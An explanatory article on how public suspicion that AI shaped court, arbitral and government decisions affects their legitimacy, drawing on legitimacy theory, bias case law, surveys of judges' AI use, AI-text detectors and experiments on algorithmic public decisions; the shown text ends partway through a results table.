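# Public suspicion of AI use and the legitimacy of courts, election bodies and regulators

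## What legitimacy is and why appearances affect it

When a court convicts, an election commission certifies the other candidate or a regulator refuses a licence, the losing side usually complies without being forced to. Political scientists and psychologists trace much of this compliance to legitimacy, the belief that an institution has the right to decide and that people ought to accept its decisions. Judges and officials in several countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work. Some people suspect AI use in particular decisions, meaning they believe without proof that AI influenced them. This suspicion can weaken an institution's legitimacy even when it is false, because legitimacy is itself a belief.

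### Legitimacy, trust and approval

Legitimacy is people's acceptance that an institution has the right to decide. In everyday speech, people often confuse it with trust and approval. A tenant who loses an eviction case may think the ruling wrong, which is a lack of approval, and the judge careless, which is a lack of trust, but still move out because they accept that courts have the right to settle such disputes. People can also trust something without accepting its right to decide. Someone may trust a chatbot to state the tax rules correctly and still find it absurd for the chatbot to impose a fine, because accuracy alone does not give it the right to do so.

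*Algocracy in the Judiciary* (Flórez Rojas, 2025) adds trustworthiness, which is an institution's actual capacity to deserve trust. A court might test a program well and review its output carefully, yet still be distrusted by litigants who cannot see any of this. Philosophers often use "legitimacy" to mean that an authority's power is justified, whatever people believe. The public could fully accept a secret and badly flawed procedure as legitimate even if it had no legitimacy in this philosophical sense. Surveys and experiments measure only what people believe about legitimacy.

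The political scientist David Easton divided public support for institutions into specific support, which is approval of an institution because of a particular decision one likes, and diffuse support, which is loyalty that survives decisions one dislikes. He described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill. Easton returned to the concept in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), when commentators spoke of a "crisis of regime" in the United States.

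Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, examined how much a single decision can reduce support for a court by comparing surveys from before and after *Dobbs*, the 2022 ruling in which the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. In three surveys between July 2020 and March 2021, around 30% of respondents gave supportive answers to none of three questions on diffuse support. The share was 45.0% in July 2022, just after the ruling, and 40.7% in February 2023. Average support was significantly lower in 2023 than in 2020, and the apparent recovery after 2022 was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the surveys did not follow the same people over time, they cannot show who changed their mind.

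*Dobbs* was an extreme case, and an ordinary unwelcome ruling seems to have much less effect. In a separate experiment, Gibson measured people's attitudes to the Court before and after telling them of a hypothetical ruling that either legalised or outlawed nearly all abortions nationwide. Chance determined whether they got the outcome they wanted. Specific support changed substantially, but diffuse support hardly changed. Gibson measured diffuse support with demanding questions, such as whether it might be better to do away with the Court if it kept making decisions that most people disagreed with.

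A court with plenty of stored goodwill can probably withstand suspicion about one ruling, but that goodwill may offer less protection than Easton's image of a reservoir implies. In *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, Menzner and Schweizer (2026) used 29 waves of a German panel survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2016 and 2024. Diffuse support was steadier than specific support, but specific support did not reliably fall first, as the theory predicts it should. A drop in almost any kind of support tended to predict later drops in the others, and earlier satisfaction did little to protect people's loyalty. The study covered attitudes to national government and democracy in one country, so its results should be applied to courts and regulators with caution.

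### Fair procedure

Gibson's work is about outcomes people dislike, whereas suspicion of AI is about how somebody reached the outcome. That makes it a matter of procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result. Tom Tyler, the psychologist most closely associated with the idea, lists four things that people look for. They want a chance to tell their side to someone who considers it (voice), the same rules for everybody (neutrality), respect for themselves and their rights, and some sign that the decision-maker is sincere and cares about getting it right (trustworthy motives).

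AI could affect all of these, for better or worse. A program that treats every file alike may look more neutral than a tired official, at least until someone finds a bias in it. Voice is harder to preserve, since a litigant who believes that software read the brief has reason to wonder whether anyone listened. Handing a case to a machine can also suggest that the person was not worth a human's time. A program has no motives that a litigant could recognise, and the judge who relied on it may seem lazy.

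Studies differ on how much each of the four factors matters. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*, reports that legitimacy depended more on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned for members of the public than on voice or neutrality. If that holds generally, a court that defends its software as consistent and unbiased is addressing the less important concern.

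Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' say in what government does, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the openness, accountability and quality of the process in between. AI can weaken input legitimacy if a supplier's choice of data or criteria displaces choices that voters or their representatives should make. It weakens throughput legitimacy when nobody can explain or contest the reasoning. It could raise or lower output legitimacy, since a program may clear a backlog but may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. German researchers have used this three-part scheme to study how people judge European Union budget decisions made by algorithms.

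### Appearance as a harm in law

Lawyers dealt with the problem of appearances long before anyone ran a survey on it. In August 1923 a motorcyclist named McCarthy collided with a motorcycle and sidecar in Sussex. The other driver claimed damages through a firm of solicitors, and the police separately charged McCarthy with dangerous driving. At the hearing of that charge, the magistrates' acting clerk, whose job was to advise them on law, was a partner in that firm. He retired with the magistrates while they considered their decision. They convicted McCarthy and fined him £10.

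In *The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924), the King's Bench Division quashed McCarthy's conviction even though it believed the magistrates' sworn statement that they had not consulted the clerk and that he had said nothing about the case. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, held that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done", and that the decision depended on what might appear to have happened while the clerk was with the magistrates. Mr Justice Lush added that it was irrelevant whether the clerk had given any advice. The conviction could have stood only if McCarthy's solicitor had known of the clerk's connection and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal, because the court would then have treated the objection as waived. Telling the defence about the connection at the start might therefore have saved the magistrates' decision.

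*Disqualification of justice, judge, or magistrate judge* (28 U.S.C. 455) similarly requires U.S. federal judges to withdraw from any proceeding in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". A separate subsection covers actual bias, so a judge who is not biased may still have to withdraw.

The word "reasonably" matters because, if every suspicion counted, a losing party could remove any judge by voicing one. In *Magill v. Porter* (2001), the House of Lords set the English test, which is whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would see a real possibility of bias. The case concerned a local-government auditor who had announced provisional findings at a press conference. Lord Hope thought this an error of judgment and accepted that it looked like self-promotion. The challenge failed because an informed observer, looking more closely at the facts,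 would not have suspected bias, though a casual one might have. Lord Hope also gave no weight to the auditor's own assurances of being unbiased, saying that "protestations of that kind are unlikely to be helpful".

Seven years later, in *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department and another* (2008), Lord Hope described the fair-minded observer in more detail. A Palestinian asylum seeker had objected to a judge who belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers, because the association's journal had printed fiercely pro-Israeli articles. The House of Lords rejected the challenge because nothing the judge had said or done tied her to those views. The observer, Lord Hope said, is "not unduly sensitive or suspicious" and reads "the text of an article as well as the headlines". But the observer is not complacent either, and Lord Walker, who agreed with the result rather reluctantly, warned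 against treating the judicial oath as enough to settle every doubt.

The observer in the *Porter* test is a legal fiction, and most of the public does not behave like her. People form views of courts from headlines and what friends tell them, so a suspicion that the test would screen out can still make them less accepting of an institution. The case law supports the claim that appearances can be a harm in their own right, but not that an institution must answer for every appearance.

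### When use and suspicion come apart

Whether AI had a part in a decision and whether people suspect that it did are separate questions, which gives four possible cases.

| | Nobody suspects AI | People suspect AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI played no part | Legitimacy depends on the usual things: the outcome, the visible procedure and existing loyalty. | Legitimacy can fall although nobody did anything wrong. Officials have to prove a negative. |
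| AI played a part | Legitimacy holds for now. Errors may go unnoticed, and later exposure can bring a sudden loss. | Legitimacy can fall because of the use, and further if officials seem to have hidden it. |

The Sussex magistrates' case fits roughly in the top right-hand cell, because the improper influence that people might suspect had not occurred. The parallel with suspected AI use is imperfect, since McCarthy could point to a proven fact, the clerk's partnership in the firm, while someone who suspects AI may have only an odd phrase in a ruling to go on. A fresh hearing before a different clerk would also have removed the Sussex problem entirely, whereas a second judge might attract the same suspicion as the first. In both settings, though, a denial carries little weight. A judge who says "I wrote this myself" offers the kind of assurance that Lord Hope set aside in the auditor's case.

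Hidden AI use that nobody suspects is a hard case because it has not yet harmed public belief in an institution's legitimacy. Some would say it isn't wrong either, since judges have always relied on law clerks without announcing it. Schwartz (2026), a California trial judge, grants in *Beyond chatbots* that judges generally do not disclose how they work with clerks and research attorneys, but thinks secrecy about AI makes matters worse because people who aren't told about it may imagine something more troubling than the reality. Schwartz also has practical reasons to want the help, with about 930 civil cases and one-third of a research attorney's time, while a federal judge may have around 350 cases and several clerks.

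An institution can end the uncertainty in the lower row by disclosing that it used AI. Exposure, in which someone else reveals the AI use, also replaces suspicion with knowledge, but the institution then does not control the timing or the explanation. Schwartz's article ends with a small example of disclosure, a note that its author used legal AI tools to prepare it.

### What "AI" can mean in a public decision

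"AI played a part" can refer to very different programs. A statistical model learns patterns from past cases and uses them to give a new case a predictive score, such as the likelihood that a defendant will miss a court date. A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote in advance, such as paying a set amount to anyone whose income is below a threshold. It does not learn from data, and many engineers would hesitate to call it AI. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which lets it summarise a file or draft a ruling in fluent prose. It can also produce fabricated citations, which are references to cases, studies or quotations that do not exist.

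Rule-based programs, predictive scores and language models fail in different ways, and outsiders have to check them differently. An auditor can read a rule-based program line by line. Researchers can test a predictive score by comparing its forecasts with what later happened, group by group. Somebody has to check each text a language model produces, citation by citation. Language models also need much less preparation. A court normally has to buy or build a risk score, while a clerk can paste a brief into a chatbot in a minute. The court may then not know whether anyone used AI on a case.

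How far a person reviews, changes or makes the decision matters as much as the type of program. Schwartz describes uses ranging from organising data and preparing summaries to proposing analyses, rulings and orders. Public discussion tends to call all of this "AI", so a scandal over a benefits calculator can affect what people think of a judge who used a chatbot to shorten a summary. Survey questions about "AI in the courts" that don't specify which kind leave respondents to imagine any kind they like.

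### How researchers measure the effect

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from two kinds of experiment. One is the vignette experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a short story that differ in one feature. For example, half might read that a judge wrote a bail decision alone, and half that the judge used a risk score. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the groups' average ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from that feature.

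A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. For example, people repeatedly choose between two courts that differ at random in who drafts the rulings, how long cases take and whether appeals are free. Researchers average across all the choices to estimate how much each feature affects them. If, hypothetically, people chose courts with AI-drafted rulings 42% of the time and courts with human-drafted rulings 58% of the time, the effect of who drafts the rulings would be 16 percentage points. Researchers could then compare this with the effect of a faster decision.

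To compare studies that use different rating scales, researchers report an effect size, d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If one group rates a decision's fairness at 4.6 out of 7 and the other at 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.6 divided by 1.5, or 0.4. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the higher group lies above the lower group's average, where 50% would mean no difference. At 0.8 the figure is 79%, so the groups still overlap considerably even when the effect is large.

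Both designs isolate causes well, but they are poor at showing what people do when their own money or liberty is at stake. They also tend to record people's reactions to one invented decision, minutes after they read about it. Those reactions are much closer to specific support than to diffuse support. In Gibson's abortion experiment, specific support clearly changed, but people's loyalty to the Court hardly did.

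## How people come to suspect that AI was used

Litigants almost never see how a judge produced a ruling, because the drafts, clerks' memos and search history stay in chambers. Anyone who wonders whether AI was used has to rely on indirect evidence, such as news that judges in general use AI tools, an odd sentence in the ruling or a score from a detection program. A litigant who lost the case also has a reason to want to believe that AI was used.

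### Use that outsiders cannot see

Some people suspect AI use because they correctly believe that many judges use it. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a short survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in four types of court. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and a further 17% weekly.

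The response rate was 22.3%, which limits what these figures can show. Although the sample was random, judges who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply. Just as possibly, judges who felt uneasy about their own use may have chosen not to. Only six of the 51 appeals judges invited responded.

Judges most often used AI for legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8%, or two judges, said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. On these figures, litigants who suspect that a judge uses AI for something will often be right, though usually not if they suspect that AI wrote the order.

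A judge can sincerely deny that AI was used in chambers and still be mistaken. When Jaitley and colleagues asked judges what they used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work, yet fifteen of those judges had already reported using a particular AI tool. A few did not know whether their staff used AI, and about a quarter had no official policy on it. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI program to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the program cited were fake.

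Use of AI in government agencies is just as hard to observe from outside. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text AI produced, to check about 3,000 public documents from American and Chinese government-related sources. Across the four American sources, the average share of text that Pangram flagged rose from almost nothing in 2021 to about 5% in early 2026, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 11%. *Military Review*, an army journal, reached 10%. Pangram found no sign of AI writing in the sample from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, but that sample covered only documents that mentioned AI. Pangram's maker paid for part of the study.

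How much the public knows about any of this is unclear. Kolmogorov Law's *New survey finds 73% of Californians unaware courts use AI* (2026), a press release from a litigation firm in Irvine, reports a poll of 400 Californian adults conducted on a single day through Pollfish, an online survey platform. In the poll, 73% said they had not known that courts in the state use AI to summarise filings and draft tentative rulings, as Los Angeles judges had begun to do in a pilot that March. The firm gives a margin of error of 4.9 points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and people who answer online polls may not be representative. Someone who has never heard of the pilot may also still suspect that a court used AI, because they assume that all office workers now use chatbots.

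### Signs in the text

Readers who suspect AI often give the writing as their reason. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments on this with about 940 participants in the United States. Participants read press releases presented as the work of freelance writers, each shown with a name and photograph. They judged whether AI had written each text, how good it was and how likely they would be to hire the writer.

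One study used press releases written entirely by people. The researchers reworded a few sentences in half of them by hand, using the long-winded phrasing and rare words that readers tend to associate with AI. For example, they changed "Meet friendly villagers" to "Encounter affable villagers". Participants wrongly judged between 35% and 42% of the texts to be AI-generated, depending on the group of writers.

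Suspicion also depended somewhat on who the writer appeared to be. Participants suspected men more often than women (42.2% against 35.3%), though the gap appeared only in texts with AI-like wording. They also suspected writers with East Asian names and faces more often than white Americans (42.0% against 35.1%), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for writing style. The difference between white and Black writers was small enough to be due to chance.

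On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' likelihood of hiring a writer fell from around 75 when they felt sure a person had written the text to around 40 when they felt sure it was AI. Ratings of quality fell too. The whole drop can't be attributed to suspicion, because the researchers did not assign suspicion at random. Some participants may have suspected AI because they found a text dull. The experiments also asked outright about AI, which probably led some participants to consider it when they otherwise wouldn't have. Still, Kadoma and colleagues cite earlier studies of chats, online dating and email in which people trusted a writer less when they suspected AI involvement or learned of it.

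These participants were not reading court rulings, but the cues they relied on are a particular problem for courts, because legal prose was long-winded and full of rare words well before language models existed. A reader who treats those features as signs of AI will find them in many rulings that judges wrote without it.

Most people are poor at telling AI-written text from human-written text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) puts typical human accuracy at 50% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Richter and Larsson in which evaluators correctly identified 67% of human-written texts but only 32% of AI-written ones. Assuming they had to choose one or the other, they labelled about a third of the texts AI-written regardless of who wrote them, so their judgments did not help distinguish the two. Practice may help.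 Atkinson and O'Bryan refer to research in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing detected AI text accurately.

### What detectors can establish

A detector's score can make a reader's suspicion more persuasive, and the best detectors are much better than an ordinary reader at identifying AI text. Researchers can estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on documents written before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of US federal courts by Shah and Levy, used the detector Pangram on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from 2019 to 2026. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. It flagged more than 18% of those filed in 2026.

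Pew Research Center ran an open version of Pangram on a much larger collection of web pages. Among pages collected in 2021, it found signs of AI writing or editing in about 1% of those on .com addresses and under 0.5% of those on US government addresses. Nearly all of these must be false alarms, and they suggest that the false-alarm rate varies with the kind of text. The figure for complaints may therefore not apply to judges' orders.

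Pew's researchers also compared two versions of the detector, which agreed on 96% of pages. They would have agreed on about 90% by chance alone, because most pages are plainly human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.61. Pew therefore warns against taking the result for any single page as a definitive verdict on who wrote it. Atkinson and O'Bryan give similar advice about government documents, partly because confident claims about single texts could produce misleading accusations.

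A detector may also be right that AI was used but mislead people about what it did. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes how detectors struggle to distinguish human writing lightly polished by AI from writing generated entirely by AI. The difference is important for a court because a judge who uses AI to tidy the grammar has still done the judging, yet the ruling could be flagged in the same way as one written entirely by AI. A litigant also can't easily examine how the detector reached its result. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for relying on a "proprietary black-box algorithm", an objection people also make to AI in courts.

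### How far a flag or a denial should change a belief

Even when a detector's error rates are known, they do not tell a reader how likely it is that AI wrote the order in front of them. That depends also on how common AI-drafted orders are in the first place, which statisticians call the base rate. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(AI, given a flag) = P(flag, given AI) × P(AI) ÷ P(flag)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-drafted court orders and 2% of human-written ones, and judges drafted 20% of orders with AI. Of 1,000 orders, 200 are AI-drafted, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 16 of the 800 human-written orders. In total, 180 of the 196 flags are correct, so a flagged order has a 92% chance of being AI-drafted.

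Now suppose that judges drafted only 2% of orders with AI, or 20 in every 1,000. The same detector flags 18 of those 20 and about 20 of the 980 human-written orders, so the chance that a flagged order is AI-drafted falls to 48%. This lower base rate is closer to what judges told Jaitley and colleagues, as 1.8% reported drafting filed documents with AI. But that figure is a share of judges rather than orders, dates from late 2025, and leaves out most drafting by clerks, so the true share of AI-drafted orders could well be higher.

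The false-alarm rate matters as much. If a detector flagged only one in 800 human-written orders, as Pangram did with the old complaints, a flagged order would have a 94% chance of being AI-written even at a base rate of 2%. But one false alarm in 800 is little evidence for such an estimate, and the real rate could easily be several times higher.

A denial does little to reduce suspicion because people who used AI are likely to deny it too. For example, if 20 of 100 judges used AI, and 16 of those 20 deny it along with all 80 non-users, then 16 of the 96 denials are false. A listener who initially thought there was a 20% chance that a judge used AI should still put it at about 17% after hearing a denial.

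The table applies these assumptions to both base rates. It uses the Richter and Larsson figures for an ordinary reader's accuracy and is based on the assumption that users are as willing to deny using AI after a flag as before one.

| What a person learns about the order | Chance of AI if 20% of orders are AI-drafted | Chance of AI if 2% are AI-drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 2% |
| An ordinary reader thinks it sounds like AI | 20% | 2% |
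| A detector flags it | 92% | 48% |
| The judge denies using AI | 17% | 1.6% |
| A detector flags it and the judge denies using AI | 90% | 42% |

A denial would be stronger evidence if lying were risky. If only two of the 20 users were willing to deny it, perhaps because they would have to do so under oath with the drafting records open to inspection, a denial would cut the suspicion from 20% to about 2%. Anyone who stays silent in this example must have used AI, because every non-user denies it. Real judges seldom answer public accusations about how they wrote a ruling, and an observer who doesn't know that may take their silence as a sign of guilt.

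People don't do this calculation when they read the news. It shows how much the evidence should sway a reasonable person, but someone who already dislikes the court may become far more convinced with much less evidence.

### The footnote in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*

Judges can come to suspect each other in much the same way. In 2021 Texas passed an election law, S.B. 1, part of which made it a crime to pay people to seek votes in person while a voter has a mail ballot at hand. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in San Antonio, struck that part down in 2024. Texas appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed his ruling on 12 February 2026.

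Judge Jones (2026), in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, wrote for the appeals court that "shoddy hypothetical analysis" was not what the federal system required. In a footnote to that sentence, she noted that the trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI as "an adjunct to his work" on a case about Texas election law, and added, "Whether it was this case is uncertain." Jones then quoted a senator's remark that AI must not replace legal judgment, and said that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools".

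Jones reversed the decision because Rodriguez had struck down the provision on hypothetical examples before anyone had enforced it, and because the order against state officials breached their immunity from suit. Neither reason depended on the footnote. But a reader who sees the word "shoddy" and then a note about AI will probably connect the two, even if the note includes a caveat about uncertainty.

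It was the same case, which Rodriguez had already named in *Judging AI* (2025), an article in the legal journal *Judicature* that describes the experiment in detail. The trial involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. A company called Merlin loaded the material into a system that could search it, summarise it and answer questions about it. Rodriguez writes that he asked Merlin to draft findings only after publishing his own ruling on the free-speech challenge, and that he does not use generative AI to draft orders that he files.

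Rodriguez first asked Merlin about the provision that later went to Jones's court. It returned twelve pages, of which only two or three were relevant, and discussed parties who were no longer in the case. A more specific request produced ten pages that he found impressive. He concluded that the tools could not yet replace judges, partly because he had needed to know the case well to write a useful request.

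Defenders of Rodriguez stressed this order of events. Zeller (2026), in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, quotes the newspaper's account that the judge and his clerks worked for ten months and issued a 140-page opinion before he ran the evidence through an AI tool "out of curiosity". eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* makes the same argument more sharply. Doug Austin, who wrote it, and David Horrigan, whose article it praises, both disclose that they have worked with Rodriguez on panels or in teaching, and Zeller is general counsel of a company that publishes advice on AI. These sources are sympathetic to Rodriguez, but they represent the newspaper passage accurately.

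Rodriguez's own article complicates the defence a little. His chambers used Merlin's search tool, which he describes as partly algorithmic, to find testimony as they began researching and drafting findings. He also used an AI summary of evidence as "a launching point" for finding the relevant passages. He does not specify when these uses occurred relative to each of the trial's several rulings. AI therefore seems to have helped with some of the work on the litigation, but nothing in his account supports the idea that it wrote the ruling under appeal or decided the case.

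Jones had a legitimate concern about appearances, but unlike the court in the Sussex case, she had only a doubt. She could have narrowed it by reading the judge's published article. She put it in a permanent public record, in a case where millions of voters had a stake in the outcome. Relations between the two courts were already strained. The Fifth Circuit said in *La Union v Abbott* (2026), an August ruling in a related appeal, that it had been "staying, vacating, and reversing those injunctions ever since" the trial court began blocking parts of S.B. 1. That background does not prove that anyone meant to discredit Rodriguez, but it made it easy for readers on both sides to interpret the footnote in light of the existing conflict.

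### A losing party's claim in *LaPaglia v. Valve*

The motive is plainer when the accuser has just lost. John LaPaglia, a computer game buyer, brought a claim that accused Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, of charging inflated prices. Michael Saydah, a private arbitrator, ruled for Valve in January 2025. Courts seldom overturn an arbitrator's decision merely because it is wrong, so a losing party has to argue that the arbitrator reached it improperly.

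In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, Morrow (2025) made three arguments on LaPaglia's behalf. The first two were that the arbitrator, Saydah, had improperly combined the claim with 22 others and had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. The third was that he had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to the petition, Saydah had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write a short article for an aviation club, and he had wanted to finish before a trip to the Galapagos. He issued his 29-page decision 15 days after the final brief, a period that included Christmas and New Year, in a case with a 2,000-page record.

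The petition also relied on the text of Saydah's decision. The decision mentioned "horror elements" in the children's game Roblox, which nobody had raised at the hearing, and gave no source. A law clerk on LaPaglia's side pasted the paragraph into ChatGPT and asked who had written it. ChatGPT answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

This evidence varies greatly in strength. Saydah admitted using ChatGPT for an article, which makes it somewhat more likely that he would use it elsewhere. The unsourced facts deserved an explanation, though human decision-makers also include things they half remember. ChatGPT's opinion adds almost nothing unless we know how often it gives the same answer about paragraphs written by people. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, called the claim "iffy" partly for that reason.

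Valve replied that the only evidence of AI use was ChatGPT's answer to the clerk about one paragraph. It then directed suspicion at LaPaglia's side, saying that another arbitrator had recently penalised LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had invented, and that the petition itself credited an 1853 case with a quotation that does not appear in it.

No court decided whether the accusation against Saydah was true. In December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition because the dispute raised no question of federal law and did not involve more than $75,000, which a federal court otherwise requires to hear such a case. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that legal observers regarded it as the first case about whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI is handing over the job, a question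 the dismissal left open.

A challenger who can point to an easily checked error is in a much stronger position. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a decision by the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot that cited nonexistent legal authorities. Jeanniot said he wrote the decision himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities without meaning to change the reasoning. He admitted that he had not checked them. Because the false authorities were in the decision itself and central to its reasoning, the court did not need a detector or a theory about prose style. It annulled the decision and gave the parties 60 days to appoint another arbitrator.

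## How citizens judge government decisions made with algorithms

In most studies of how people react to government decisions made with AI, researchers tell participants that an algorithm decided about a visa, a daycare place or a budget, so participants do not have to guess whether AI was involved. The researchers then ask whether the decision was fair or whether participants accept it. The results vary a good deal, and people do not always prefer a human decision-maker.

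### Aversion and appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 article by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In their forecasting experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to rely on it, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a person. Aversion in this original sense leads people to rely on the worse forecaster.

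In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person, though this preference disappeared when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Both findings can be true, since people may begin with a good opinion of an algorithm and lose it once they see an error.

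Neither result applies directly to government decisions. A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but whether a family should get a daycare place depends on rules and priorities that people dispute. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) describes several ways researchers look for aversion to algorithms. Some let people choose between a human and an algorithm, some measure how closely people follow each one's advice, and others ask for ratings of fairness or trust. Several of the best-known experiments on public decisions use ratings. A low rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person can think a program is accurate and still object to it making the decision.

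### When an algorithm replaces the official

In April 2019 German researchers tested reactions to the annual budget of the European Union (EU), a decision with no single right answer. They gave 572 people a text of about 250 words on how the EU sets its budget, with a pie chart of how it divides the money. Everyone received the same material except for the closing paragraph, which said either that politicians decided alone, that an algorithm decided alone, or that politicians passed a budget an algorithm had suggested.

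Participants rated the algorithm acting alone lowest on five-point scales. Compared with politicians acting alone, it scored 0.49 points lower on citizens' say in the decision and 0.35 lower on the fairness and appropriateness of the process. Participants were also less willing to accept its decision, by 0.35 points. They thought the algorithm less likely than the politicians to achieve the budget's goals (3.15 against 3.37), although the researchers had expected the opposite.

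Ratings barely fell when politicians used the algorithm but kept the final decision. Only the rating for citizens' say in the decision fell clearly, by 0.26 points, and it was already low, at 1.90 out of 5, when politicians acted alone. The participants were volunteers from a research panel, and 59% had a university-level education, so the exact figures may not hold for Germans in general. The text they read also did not explain how the algorithm determined that one budget was better than another, which may have lowered its ratings.

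Henning and Langenbach studied decisions about individuals, with 4,250 participants who matched the German population on age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people: an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a graduate applying for a master's course in psychology. The authority's letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

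The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some mentioned only the "applicable regulations", and some stated the general rule. Others explained the individual case, for example by telling the mother that her chosen centres were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

On a seven-point scale, people rated automated decisions 0.42 points less fair on average. The gap was about 0.58 when the letter gave no reasons and about 0.2 when it explained the individual case. For the university application, such an explanation reduced the gap to less than 0.1, which could easily be chance. For daycare, a gap of 0.26 to 0.36 remained. Mentioning the applicable regulations did not narrow the gap.

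An unexplained automated decision scored an estimated 0.58 points lower than an unexplained human one. Explaining the cause of an automated decision added about 1.21 points, so an explained automated decision scored roughly 0.6 points higher than an unexplained human one. These participants cared more about getting a proper reason than about whether a person or a machine had decided.

### When people dislike the outcome

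In March and April 2021, while Germany was rationing COVID-19 vaccines, researchers there tested whether an unwelcome decision does more damage when an algorithm makes it. They told 1,602 people that either teachers or prisoners would go to the front of the queue. The decision came from either an algorithm or the country's expert commission on vaccination.

Participants had already rated how they would feel about early vaccination for each group, with averages of 4.31 out of 5 for teachers and 2.09 for prisoners. Putting prisoners first lowered the decision's perceived legitimacy by 0.66 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers found no sign that this loss depended on whether the algorithm or the commission had decided. They had also expected people who trusted the decision-maker to react less negatively to the unwelcome decision, but this did not happen for either the algorithm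 or the commission.

In this study, people's opinion of the outcome mattered a great deal, and whether a human or a machine made the decision did not noticeably change that. This is evidence against the idea that people will tolerate a disappointing decision from a human but not from a machine, although one study that finds no difference does not prove there is none.

In the original research, people became averse to an algorithm after seeing it err, but the experiments on the budget, the official letters and the vaccine queue did not show participants any errors. A real error occurred in Bavaria in early 2021. The state's vaccine booking system ranked people in the top-priority group by age, but assigned those under 80 a random value between 80 and 100. Most of them therefore ranked above people who were exactly 80, few of whom got an appointment. People complained, and staff had to contact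 the missed 80-year-olds by hand. Because the complaints were about a mistake, they are little evidence of how people would have judged a system that worked.

### What people will trade for human involvement

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) examines how much people would give up to have a person involved in a decision, which ratings of single decisions don't show. In a conjoint experiment in December 2019, 2,143 people in the UK repeatedly chose between two systems for processing permit applications. Everyone judged systems for work visas. Half then judged systems for parking permits that councils issued by location, with little discretion. The other half judged systems for parking permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, with a lot of discretion.

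The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people chose a system with each feature.

| Feature | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No public details of how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
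| Official makes 25% of the decision, not 0% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official makes 50% of the decision, not 0% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

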